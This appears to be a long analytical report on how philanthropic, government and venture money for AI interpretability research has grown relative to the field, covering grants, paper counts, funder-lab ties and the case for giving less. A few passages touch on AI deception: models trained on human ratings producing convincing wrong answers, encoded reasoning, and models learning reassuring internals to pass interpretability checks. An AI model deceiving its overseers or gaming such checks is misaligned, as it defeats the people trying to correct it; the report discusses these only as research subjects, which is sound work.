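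Feng's earlier research found that models trained on human ratings can learn to produce answers that look right to people but are wrong. The new project will develop benchmarks for measuring such deception and ways for people to detect it by interacting with a model. This fits the call's area on models that exploit mistakes in human oversight, which was not one of the seven areas under model transparency. The announcement mentions no work on weights or activations, so the $1.5 million does not count as interpretability funding. Feng also received an award from Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme for the same work.

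Redwood's $1.1 million, which is not included in the count, also came through the call. Sarah Wiegreffe's $270,000 grant may have too. Her project fits two of the call's areas, encoded reasoning and externalizing reasoning, but the University of Maryland does not name the call in its announcement.

The grant most likely to be an interpretability award from this call is Open Philanthropy's $743,500 for Christopher Potts at Stanford, which dates from April 2025, about two months after the call opened. Potts would have had to apply early to receive it that quickly, and the grant may be unrelated to the call. The count of named grants already includes it, so the total is the same either way.

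The awards to Feng, Brantley and Redwood total $2.6 million, or 6.5 per cent of the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend. None is a named interpretability grant, but with so much of the money unaccounted for, that is weak evidence about the rest. An equal split of the $40 million among Open Philanthropy's 21 areas would have given $13.3 million to the seven under model transparency, about three and a half times the total of all the named philanthropic grants counted so far.

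Schmidt Sciences was due to decide on its pilot in summer 2026 but does not appear to have announced any awards, so the count does not yet include any from the pilot.

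## When outside money arrived relative to the field's growth

The interpretability field was much larger when Open Philanthropy issued its 2025 call for proposals than when it issued its 2021 call. Outside money may have built the field, grown alongside it, or arrived once it was well established, and the order of events would be different in each case.

If outside money came before the field grew, grants should rise while papers and researchers are still scarce. Papers should increase a year or two later, once grantees have finished and published their work, and many of the early ones should come from those grantees. If money and research grew together, both should rise in the same years, as funders enlarge their grants to groups that produce results. If the money came after the growth, papers and research groups should multiply first, and most grants should go to people who already have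 a research record.

Whether outside money arrived early or late may depend on the part of the field. A grant that comes late compared with Anthropic's research may be very early for a university laboratory.

### Counting the field

Nobody keeps an official count of interpretability research. The broadest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses keywords to count papers accepted at six AI conferences. It lists 134 papers on transparency and explainability for 2020 and 405 for 2025, but many of these probably don't examine a model's internals. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counts papers by conference track instead. ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing, published 90 papers in the interpretability and analysis track in 2020 and 160 in 2023. This track grew the fastest of those compared, though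 it also includes studies of how models behave.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a narrower count, based on keywords extracted from 80,814 papers accepted at five conferences between 2017 and 2025. "Mechanistic interpretability" came up in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences were also growing, so the share of papers rose more slowly, from 1.1 to 5.1 per thousand.

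This count can miss papers about circuits that never use the phrase. Academic databases also omit much of the early mechanistic work, which researchers published on blogs and forums, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Their search of one large database, Web of Science, found only 23 publications on mechanistic interpretability for 2024.

Researchers submit work to workshops at an earlier stage. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by people who helped run the workshop, reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) reports that over 600 people attended in 2025.

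Some of the later growth came from low-quality AI-generated papers. Single-author papers, which read as AI-generated more often than average, rose from 9 to 24 per cent of submissions. Excluding them, submissions still grew more than fourfold, from about 130 to 610. But AI tools also help teams write papers faster, so the number of researchers has probably grown less than the number of submissions.

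*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists safety organisations with their founding year, main subject and estimated full-time staff. Ten have interpretability as their main subject and employ 122 people in total, 40 of them at Anthropic. The analysis applies each organisation's 2025 headcount to every year since its founding, which overstates staff numbers in earlier years. It also gives each organisation only one subject. Google DeepMind is listed under miscellaneous safety research, so the total excludes its interpretability team. Redwood is listed under AI control and Apollo under evaluations.

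### Ten years of research and grants

The table below shows these measures alongside outside funding. The milestones come from Barez, Wu and colleagues' history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Grants are in millions of dollars, with the full amount counted in the year of the award. The researcher column excludes Anthropic. A dash means there is no figure or no grant on record.

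| Year and milestone | Explainability papers, six conferences | Mechanistic papers, five conferences | Workshop submissions | Researchers | Named grants | Mixed grants | General support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: feature visualisation | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2020: Circuits articles | 134 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
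| 2021 | 189 | – | – | – | – | – | 9.4 (Redwood) |
| 2022: induction heads | 231 | – | – | 17 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 10.7 (Redwood) |
| 2023 | 393 | 13 | – | 25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.8 (Redwood, Apollo) |
| 2024: large sparse autoencoders | 355 | 27 | 143 | 82 | 10.8 (9.0 from NSF) | 1.0 | 2.2 (Apollo) |
| 2025 | 405 | 100 | 320 | 82 | 0.7 | – | 28.7 (FAR.AI) |
| 2026 | – | – | 801 | – | – | 0.3 | Over 230 (Resolution, Redwood) |

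The table omits three named grants, worth $410,000 together, because their dates are unclear. It also omits Open Philanthropy's $1,557,000 for Timaeus. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists three smaller funders of Timaeus but not Open Philanthropy, so most or all of that money probably came later. The table also excludes regrants and stipends, which are too small to change the pattern.

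DARPA's Explainable AI programme funded academics from 2017 to 2020, but those years are marked with dashes because nobody has published how much of its budget paid for research on model internals.

More than two thirds of the 57 researchers added in 2024 work at two new organisations, Goodfire (29) and Transluce (15). Goodfire is a for-profit company, so philanthropists or governments may not have funded the increase in researchers outside the big labs.

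### From the Circuits articles to the first papers

The first Circuits article appeared in March 2020. Asya Bergal, posting as abergal (2021), published the final call for proposals, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, on 28 October 2021. The awards followed in April 2022. MEMIT, a method for editing thousands of facts at once, appeared that October with an acknowledgement of the grant.

| Step | From | To | Lag |
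|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits articles to final call | March 2020 | October 2021 | 19 months |
| Final call to awards | October 2021 | April 2022 | 6 months |
| Awards to an early paper | April 2022 | October 2022 | 6 months |

The sequence took 31 months, and more than half of that passed before the final call. Open Philanthropy extended the application deadline by a week, to 17 January 2022, and made the awards between 10 and 15 weeks later.

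Six months is near the short end for producing a paper. MEMIT extends ROME, so Bau and Belinkov had earlier work to build on. Sam Marks also published *Sparse Feature Circuits* about six months after his award, but other papers took longer. Redwood's study of how GPT-2 small chooses a name came out a year after Redwood's first grants, and Belinkov's work on finding circuits with less computation came out nearly two years after the April 2022 awards.

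Conferences add a further delay. MEMIT was available online in October 2022, but ICLR accepted it for its 2023 conference, so it counts as a 2023 paper in tallies of accepted papers. The April 2022 awards are therefore very unlikely to have affected conference counts before 2023.

By then the broader field was already growing. The explainability papers in Stanford HAI's count rose by 72 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while total papers at three of its six conferences rose by 37 per cent. Over the next three years, explainability papers rose by 75 per cent and total papers at the three conferences by 147 per cent. Explainability research was thus growing faster than the conferences before the awards and probably more slowly afterwards, just when mechanistic interpretability began to grow rapidly. The broader count therefore doesn't show any effect the grants had on mechanistic work.

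Large grants can now come much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million award for a new institute of mathematicians working on AI safety. Staff approved the award 12 days after the first conversation.

### What Redwood's money changes

The timeline depends heavily on whether general support is counted. The first named grant, to Bau's laboratory, came in November 2022, 32 months after the first Circuits article. The April 2022 awards, a mixed grant, came 25 months after the article. Redwood received its first general support in November 2021, 20 months after the article and within weeks of the final call.

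The choice of what to count matters even more for the amounts. Of all the dated money awarded through 2025, the share that arrived by the end of 2022 was:

| Money included | Share awarded by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Named grants | 5% |
| Named grants and Redwood's estimated spending on interpretability | 10–34% |
| Named grants, mixed grants and all of Redwood's general support | 67% |

The first figure is low partly because NSF granted $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric in 2024. Excluding that grant, 18 per cent of the named money had arrived by the end of 2022. The range in the second row comes from the earlier estimates that Redwood spent between $0.7 million and about $8 million on interpretability, most of it in 2022.

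Funders appear to have largely missed the early years if only named grants are counted, but to have moved in quickly at the start if all the money for Redwood and the full April 2022 awards are included. The 67 per cent figure is certainly too high for interpretability funding, because much of the money paid for other work. The middle range is more realistic for Redwood, but it leaves out the six interpretability recipients of April 2022. If they received about $4.2 million, as an equal split would imply, the range becomes 32 to 46 per cent.

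The best available estimate is that between a third and a half of the money had arrived by the end of 2022. That is early for mechanistic research outside the labs, since Khanbayov and Kurban found only 13 papers at five major conferences a year later.

### The fall before the rise

Funding didn't grow steadily after 2022. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the grants listed under risks from advanced AI in Open Philanthropy's database by subject, leaving out policy work. The author spent a few hours on the analysis, sorted most grants by name alone, and warned that the sorting contained errors.

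Technical safety grants other than those for evaluations and benchmarks fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. They were projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024, 83 per cent less than in 2022. By October 2024, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants that year, but 68 per cent of that was for evaluations and benchmarks, mostly from a call for proposals on benchmarks for language models.

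Two items can account for all of the first drop. Open Philanthropy's database listed the April 2022 awards at $15.7 million at the time, and there was no similar call in 2023. Redwood's general support was also $5.4 million lower in 2023. Together, these differences come to $21.1 million, more than the total decline of $18.7 million, so if the analysis included both items, everything else grew slightly. Because one call and one grantee can change the annual total this much, a one-year drop is weak evidence that a funder has lost interest in a subject.

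The projection for 2024 was probably too low. About $9 million of the $28 million was not for evaluations, and scaling that from ten months to twelve gives roughly $10.8 million. This assumes that grants arrive evenly and that the database is up to date, but awards can take months to appear in it. The funder's successor, Coefficient Giving, later reported $46 million in technical safety giving for 2024, $18 million more than the database showed in October. Even if none of the additional money was for evaluations, funding for other technical safety work would have been about $27 million, 57 per cent below 2022. The two sources may define technical safety differently, but a substantial fall seems likely.

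The analysis can't show how interpretability funding changed, because grants titled "General Support" don't specify a subject. Open Philanthropy's grants that name interpretability fell from $0.6 million in 2022 to $0.2 million in 2023, then rose to $1.8 million in 2024. They tripled over a period in which funding for most other technical safety work fell. But the 2024 figure consists of only two grants, to Bau and to Atticus Geiger.

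### The rise of 2025 and 2026

MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers, puts the team's 2025 grants at over $150 million, consistent with the $157 million Coefficient Giving has reported. The funder's published grants for all AI safety work, including policy and governance, totaled about $400 million.

| Coefficient Giving, $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
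|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety without evaluations, outside analysis | 62.1 | 43.4 | 10.8 (projected) | – | – |
| Technical safety | – | – | 46 | 157 | – |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | – | – | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 (expected) |

Each row of the table covers a different set of grants, so the difference between $10.8 million and over $1 billion is not growth. Within its own row, funding for technical safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Funding for the wider category doubled in 2025 and should almost triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

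Other funders were much smaller. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million and Manifund about $6 million, and Schmidt Sciences announced its $10 million for safety testing and evaluation. None of them published a separate total for interpretability.

Much of the new money goes to whole organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments made in 2025. The main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $160 million for Resolution. Redwood's new award is nearly three times its general support from 2021 to 2023, but it stopped most of its interpretability research in 2023. Resolution's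 research includes the work of Timaeus, so some of its money will probably pay for interpretability.

The named grants identified for 2025 total $743,500, less than half a per cent of Coefficient Giving's technical safety funding that year. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the public record of that year's awards is incomplete. Total safety funding is therefore a poor guide to how much interpretability researchers received.

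### Why the order of events can't show the cause

Suppose a laboratory publishes two papers in the year before a grant and six in the year after. If a new open-weight model had made the subject popular, the laboratory might have published five without the grant, in which case the grant caused one additional paper. If it would have stayed at two, the grant caused four. The dates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine how many papers the grant caused.

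Language models are an obvious common cause of the growth in research and the new funding. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 944 papers with a language-model keyword in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Better models gave interpretability researchers more to explain and made donors more worried about AI. Coefficient Giving says it expanded recently mainly because powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had expected and because it wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. Neither reason has much to do with the number of interpretability papers. The 2026 funding came after the growth in research, but that growth did not necessarily attract it.

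The labs also influenced the grants directly. Chris Olah, who had led the Circuits work, wrote the interpretability part of the 2021 call for Bergal and Beckstead. The first Circuits article and the call, which came 19 months later, were therefore not independent events. Without the Circuits articles, Open Philanthropy might not have had an interpretability programme to fund, and some university researchers might have heard of that programme much later if there had been no call.

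Funders also choose promising people like Bau, whose groups tend to publish more whether or not a particular funder supports them. Researchers can start work before a grant arrives. Open Philanthropy circulated its draft call in August 2021, eight months before the awards, so applicants had time to develop ideas they expected it to support.

The data are too sparse to separate these effects statistically. The narrow count of papers covers only three years, and most of the money came from one call for proposals, a few grants to Redwood and one federal award.

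### Which account fits which years

Up to 2020, whether outside money arrived before or after the field's growth depends on the kind of interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two works on explainable AI in Web of Science for 2017, the year DARPA's programme began, and 22 for 2018, followed by rapid growth. These dates fit the idea that money came first, though some researchers may have adopted the programme's name for work they were already doing. Academic research on model internals began before any of the philanthropic grants in the table, and Barez and colleagues describe a rich literature on probes between 2016 and 2019. The Circuits work came from frontier lab researchers, and philanthropic money followed it by more than a year and a half.

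Money for mechanistic interpretability outside the labs came early, from 2021 to 2023. Open Philanthropy supported Redwood and the six university recipients when few outsiders did this kind of research. Even by the generous headcount, there were only 17 in 2022, 12 of them in Bau's group. Redwood, Bau and Belinkov then produced some of the best-known early work. This is good evidence that money helped start the field outside the labs, but poor evidence that it started the field as a whole, since Anthropic's team already existed and ACL and EMNLP were publishing about a hundred interpretability papers a year.

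The claim that money came first is harder to reconcile with 2024 and 2025. The largest jump in mechanistic papers came in 2025, from 27 to 100. If more grants had led to more papers within a year or two, the 2022 awards should have had their main effect in 2023 and 2024, and the leaner years of funding that followed should have slowed growth. Most of the research behind the 2025 papers must have been done in 2024 or early 2025, before the new money from Coefficient Giving could have paid for much of it.

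Early grants can take effect slowly, because a funded group trains students and releases tools that others use without a grant. A free library for training sparse autoencoders, for example, may contribute to papers for years. But over that longer period, lab research, better models and cheap AI assistance also have more time to contribute. For these two years, the evidence is consistent with funding and research growing together, but only because of NSF's award, the renewals for Bau and the new grants to Geiger and Christopher Potts. Total philanthropic funding for technical safety fell for part of that time.

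The large increase in outside funding since 2025 followed the growth in research. By the time Open Philanthropy opened its call in February 2025, mechanistic interpretability had its own international workshop, dozens of outside researchers and a long list of open problems. When Coefficient Giving committed its $352 million in August 2026, the workshop had just received 801 submissions. Khanbayov and Kurban think the subject could reach 300 to 500 conference papers a year by 2027. They base this partly on a set of warning signs that would have flagged 71 topics in 2022, of which only 19 at least tripled. Even if their forecast is right, most of that growth could have begun before the new money arrived.

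## Whether outside money paid for work the labs would not have done

A grant's additionality is the extent to which it led to research that would not otherwise have happened. Without the grant, the researcher might have done the same work unpaid or found another funder, or a frontier lab might have done the work and published it. The order of events can't establish what a grant caused, but individual cases can narrow the possibilities.

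A grant's effect also depends on when a lab would have done the same work. Suppose a grant pays for a software tool that stays useful for five years. Without the grant, there is an even chance that a lab would have released an equivalent a year later, and an even chance that no lab ever would. The grant adds one year of use in the first case and five in the second, or three on average. If a lab would have built the tool but kept it private, the grant still adds all five years, because nobody outside the lab could have used the lab's version.

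### A tool, a negative result and a researcher

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a fairly clear case of outside money paying for work the labs would not have done. Anthropic had already built a similar tool, Garçon, but only for its own researchers, so NSF's money paid for something a lab had partly built but not shared. NSF did not pay for the models that NDIF hosts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B and released the weights, and without such releases NDIF would have little to host.

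Criticism of the labs' methods is a less convincing case, because a lab may publish results against a method it has invested in heavily. Lovis Heindrich used his $11,000 regrant to show that sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. But *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In one of the researchers' tests, on detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the method did worse than a simple baseline.

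Heindrich's test of a different concept on five datasets was worth the $11,000 grant, though the field would probably have learned the main lesson anyway. Neel Nanda, the regrantor, works at Google DeepMind, so the outside study was not entirely independent of the lab's thinking.

Joseph Bloom's career shows how hard it is to judge the effect of money for training. Without the $25,000 from Manifund's regrantors, he might have continued his independent research anyway, or a lab might have hired him. At a lab, he would probably have written software for its own staff instead of releasing the SAELens library publicly. Nanda had also mentored him, which may have helped him as much as the money.

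Manifund describes regranting as a way to start independent organisations instead of concentrating talent in the labs. It gives the example of Timaeus, which it thinks raised more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund because of early public comments by two regrantors, Ryan Kidd and Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund also says it looks for "opportunities OpenPhil might miss", but a grant that fits this description can still pay for work that a lab would have done.

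### Lab teams and venture capital

| Money | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Named grants | $12.8 million | All grants in the count, with NSF's full $9 million |
| Named and mixed grants | $31.0 million | Mixed grants at their full amounts |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | About $12 million a year | A rough estimate of base salaries only |
| Goodfire | $200 million | Two rounds of venture investment |

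Goodfire, which develops and sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). It announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The two rounds total almost 16 times the named grants. Some of that money will pay for products and sales, and the investors expect a return, so Goodfire has less reason than a university to work on something it can't sell.

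At least one lab has since come to value it more. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. By the headcount used earlier, Goodfire employs more than a third of the interpretability staff outside Anthropic, and a purchase would have moved all of them into a frontier lab.

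The estimate for Anthropic uses the same headcount, which puts its team at 40. Anthropic's job notice for a *Research Manager, Interpretability* lists a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000. If the average across the team is $300,000, base salaries alone cost $12 million a year. That is nearly as much as all the named grants combined, some of which run for several years.

The true cost could be several times higher. None of the frontier labs appears to publish its spending on interpretability, and even an insider might struggle to calculate it. Employees receive part of their pay in shares. An experiment on the lab's own hardware may take processor time from another project without producing a bill. An engineer who writes software for reading activations may help both the interpretability team and the team preparing a model for release.

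### Ties between funders and labs

Chris Olah was at Anthropic when he wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals. The funder published his text, and few people knew the subject as well as he did, but he was setting the conditions for a kind of research he had helped invent. Someone who wanted to study broad patterns of activity in a network, without translating its weights into algorithms, would have had trouble meeting those conditions.

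Four years later, someone who had worked for a grantee contributed to the equivalent text, the 2025 call for proposals. According to Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel*, he did interpretability research at Apollo before becoming a grantmaker in November 2024. He described his first year in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), and a colleague replied that his contributions to the interpretability part of the call had brought in better proposals. The call welcomed attempts to break down a model's weights, which was Apollo's approach. This does not prove favouritism, because a funder that refused to hire anyone with such a background would have nobody able to judge the applications.

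Donors have also invested in the labs. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, also took part. Schmidt has also invested in Goodfire, so he could profit if the field his foundation supports becomes commercially useful.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have responded to this concern. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that they transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025. Their spokesperson told The New York Times that they wanted to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The transfer addresses personal gain, but it does not make the couple's philanthropy independent of Anthropic's success, because the nonprofit will have more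 to give away if the shares rise.

Funders and labs also have family and staff links. When Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in early 2025 after leaving Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

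People have also moved in the other direction, from outside funding into labs, government and grantmaking:

| Person | Earlier outside support | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 from Open Philanthropy | Google DeepMind; also a Manifund regrantor |
| Arthur Conmy | Work on Redwood's name circuit | Google DeepMind |
| Alex Cloud | Gradient routing paper, helped by a $16,047 regrant | Anthropic |
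| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 from Manifund regrantors | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jake Mendel | Work at Apollo | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |

When a grantee joins a lab, the public may lose a source of independent research, and the lab gains a researcher whose training it did not pay for. The grant still had an effect if the person would otherwise have left the field, but it also partly subsidised the lab's recruitment. A young researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic may also hesitate to spend a year criticising Anthropic's methods.

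None of these ties shows that anyone made a grant to please a lab, and two cases are evidence against it. Redwood's leaders, whom Open Philanthropy had supported with $25 million, became some of mechanistic interpretability's harshest critics. The 2025 call described the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, a method Anthropic had heavily promoted. The more likely danger is that a small group of people who read the same papers and have worked together will agree too easily about what is promising.

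Disclosure helps with this, but funders differ in how much they disclose. Nanda disclosed his ties to Tom McGrath's sparse autoencoder project when he funded it. Manifund publishes the reasoning behind each regrant and believes it gives more detail than any other AI safety grantmaker. Coefficient Giving stopped writing summaries of most grants in mid-2025, so readers have fewer places to learn about conflicts of interest.

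### Donors with shares in AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made it much harder to separate lab money from outside money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a plan to put 5 per cent of the company's shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the fund's 846.8 million shares at about $74 billion, based on the closing price on 23 November. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the fund's value by about $847 million, over five times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025.

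Interpretability researchers outside Anthropic may receive little of the fund's money. Anthropic says that it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because such work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. When describing the fund, it mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and the effects of AI on jobs. But plans may change, and even 0.1 per cent of the fund would be $74 million, almost six times the total of all the named grants.

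Anthropic's explanation also bears on whether the labs would have done the work anyway. A company that expects to profit from interpretability will pay for the parts that improve its products, even without philanthropic funding. It has less reason to pay for tools that its competitors can use or tests that might embarrass it.

Employees are a separate source of funding. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every share pledged by newer ones. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, the company adds 3,000, for a total of 4,000 shares worth about $350,000 at the price on 23 November.

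The largest and least certain promise comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who intend to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price. In its filing for investors, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give, and may have to wait up to a year to sell or transfer their shares. Most employees have to wait until spring 2027.

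The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a nonprofit that can appoint OpenAI's board and holds a 26 per cent stake in the company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values that stake at about $130 billion. Because the foundation is a nonprofit, its grants to a university would be philanthropic in the ordinary legal sense, but a researcher who used the money to criticise OpenAI's models would be criticising a company that her funder controls.

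Outside money is usually defined by who receives it, so a grant to a university counts no matter which of these donors pays. To judge independence, it makes more sense to ask who chose the project and whether that person gains if a lab does well. A grant from Anthropic's wholly owned fund is company money. An employee's gift falls somewhere between company money and independent money, as does a grant from a traditional foundation whose founder holds AI shares. With each award, funders could publish who chose the project and whether that person stands to gain.

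Recipients can partly protect themselves by asking for several years' money in advance, so that a donor can't react to an unwelcome paper by withholding the next payment. Donors without shares in AI companies could give priority to work that tests the labs' claims, though there may not be many such donors left among the field's large funders.

### The case for giving less

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott want funders and companies to put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. They think its track record should determine how much attention it gets, rather than "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Someone arguing against outside funding in particular has to claim that the labs already pay for this research, that its results have been disappointing, and that other safety work is more neglected.

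The labs fund interpretability research themselves. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in companies that work on it. He wanted interpretability methods to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Anthropic also hoped the work would give it a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need an explanation for a decision.

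Yet Amodei also called for many more academic and independent researchers. He argued that much of the work resembles basic science and does not need enormous computing resources. He stands to benefit, since a larger field produces ideas and future employees for Anthropic. He also complained of cultural resistance in universities, citing reports that organisers of a major conference had rejected a popular workshop on weak grounds. If he was right, researchers may find it hard to get ordinary academic funding for interpretability, and philanthropic grants would then have more effect.

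Amodei's essay contains a better argument for outsiders, though he makes it about methods rather than people. He compares interpretability to a hidden exam. Developers train a model to appear well behaved, and they can examine its internals to check whether the training worked. They must not train the model on the results of that check, because it could learn to produce reassuring internals. They should also use the check sparingly, because every correction they make in response reveals a little of the exam.

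But a lab that follows this advice still designs and judges its own tests. Suppose its interpretability team finds a worrying feature in a model a week before release. The team has to decide whether the finding is solid enough to justify a delay, and then convince people who have a strong reason to doubt it. A university researcher has her own incentives, such as wanting a striking paper, but she doesn't lose money if the release is late. She can also repeat an experiment the lab has reported and publish the result if the replication fails.

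The case that academic grants paid for work the labs would not have done rests more on independent checking than on different research topics. Sharkey and colleagues, who came from both labs and universities, wrote a joint review of open problems, so the two groups largely agreed on what needed solving. But a grant for independent checks on a lab's newest model is worth much less if the lab won't provide access.

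Hendrycks and Hiscott begin their discussion of results with a theoretical objection. A large model's weights fill about a terabyte, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it is likely to omit the rare cases in which AI systems are most dangerous. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule.

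This is a strong objection to the hope of understanding a whole network, but a weaker one to a narrower project. An auditor checking whether a model is lying about one subject doesn't need a kilobyte that accounts for everything else.

They also describe several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision, but researchers found in 2020 that the maps hardly changed when some of the network's layers were replaced with random numbers. Other researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to a different kind when they used another set of texts. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but their account became less accurate when they slightly changed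 the format of the questions.

These are real failures, but the list leaves out the successes with fact editing and with removing gender bias from a classifier. According to the newsletter version of the essay, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but the website version limits this to sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. It also requires access to activations, so a funder who accepted their whole argument could move money within interpretability instead of withdrawing it.

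Anthropic has since described methods that translate a model's activations into readable text, which it uses to look for unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning in real models. Amodei also described an exercise in which one team hid a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. The exercise shows that interpretability tools can help an investigator, but it does not establish that teams with the tools did better than teams without them.

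Whether mechanistic interpretability is neglected depends on what one counts. The field is not short of money compared with most safety research if one includes the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Goodfire's $200 million. Philanthropy is a small part of that funding, and cutting the few named grants would free little money for other subjects. Publicly available tools and independent tests of the labs' methods are much more neglected than the field as a whole.

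The best argument for giving less is that funders should be selective. A grant to train another sparse autoencoder, on a problem that three companies are already working on, adds little beyond what would have been done anyway, even if the research is good. Google DeepMind's own plans were one reason Nanda gave McGrath less than he had asked for.

### Too few proposals and too few grantmakers

Funders often say their main constraint is people rather than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Each would then direct an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* calls for dozens more grantmakers.

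In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team had only three grant investigators and expected to give more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator. Mendel recalled that the team had no other candidates left when it offered him the job. The funder wanted to hire people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them preferred to stay in research. It was willing to lower its hiring standards a little but feared the long-term effects of lowering them a lot.

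The shortage of staff contributes to the shortage of strong proposals. Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better applications by writing calls for proposals, suggesting subjects to researchers, and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. Jason Gross, for example, asked him for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million for a more ambitious project, and they later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving that software behaves as intended. Both told Mendel that they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. The case shows how a grantmaker can help create a proposal that nobody would otherwise have submitted, although the project was not interpretability research.

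Mendel's colleague similarly thought that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, and many of the researchers he funded would not have worked on AI safety at all. This is about as direct as public evidence of additionality gets. But it comes from a recruitment discussion, and it compares the grants with what Coefficient Giving would have done without one employee, so it doesn't show whether a lab would have produced the same research.

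The same colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other subjects as large and promising as interpretability, because nobody on the staff knew them well enough. That supports the argument about neglect better than the dollar totals do. The team has three investigators, and the time they spend on interpretability proposals leaves less for finding out what else the money could fund.

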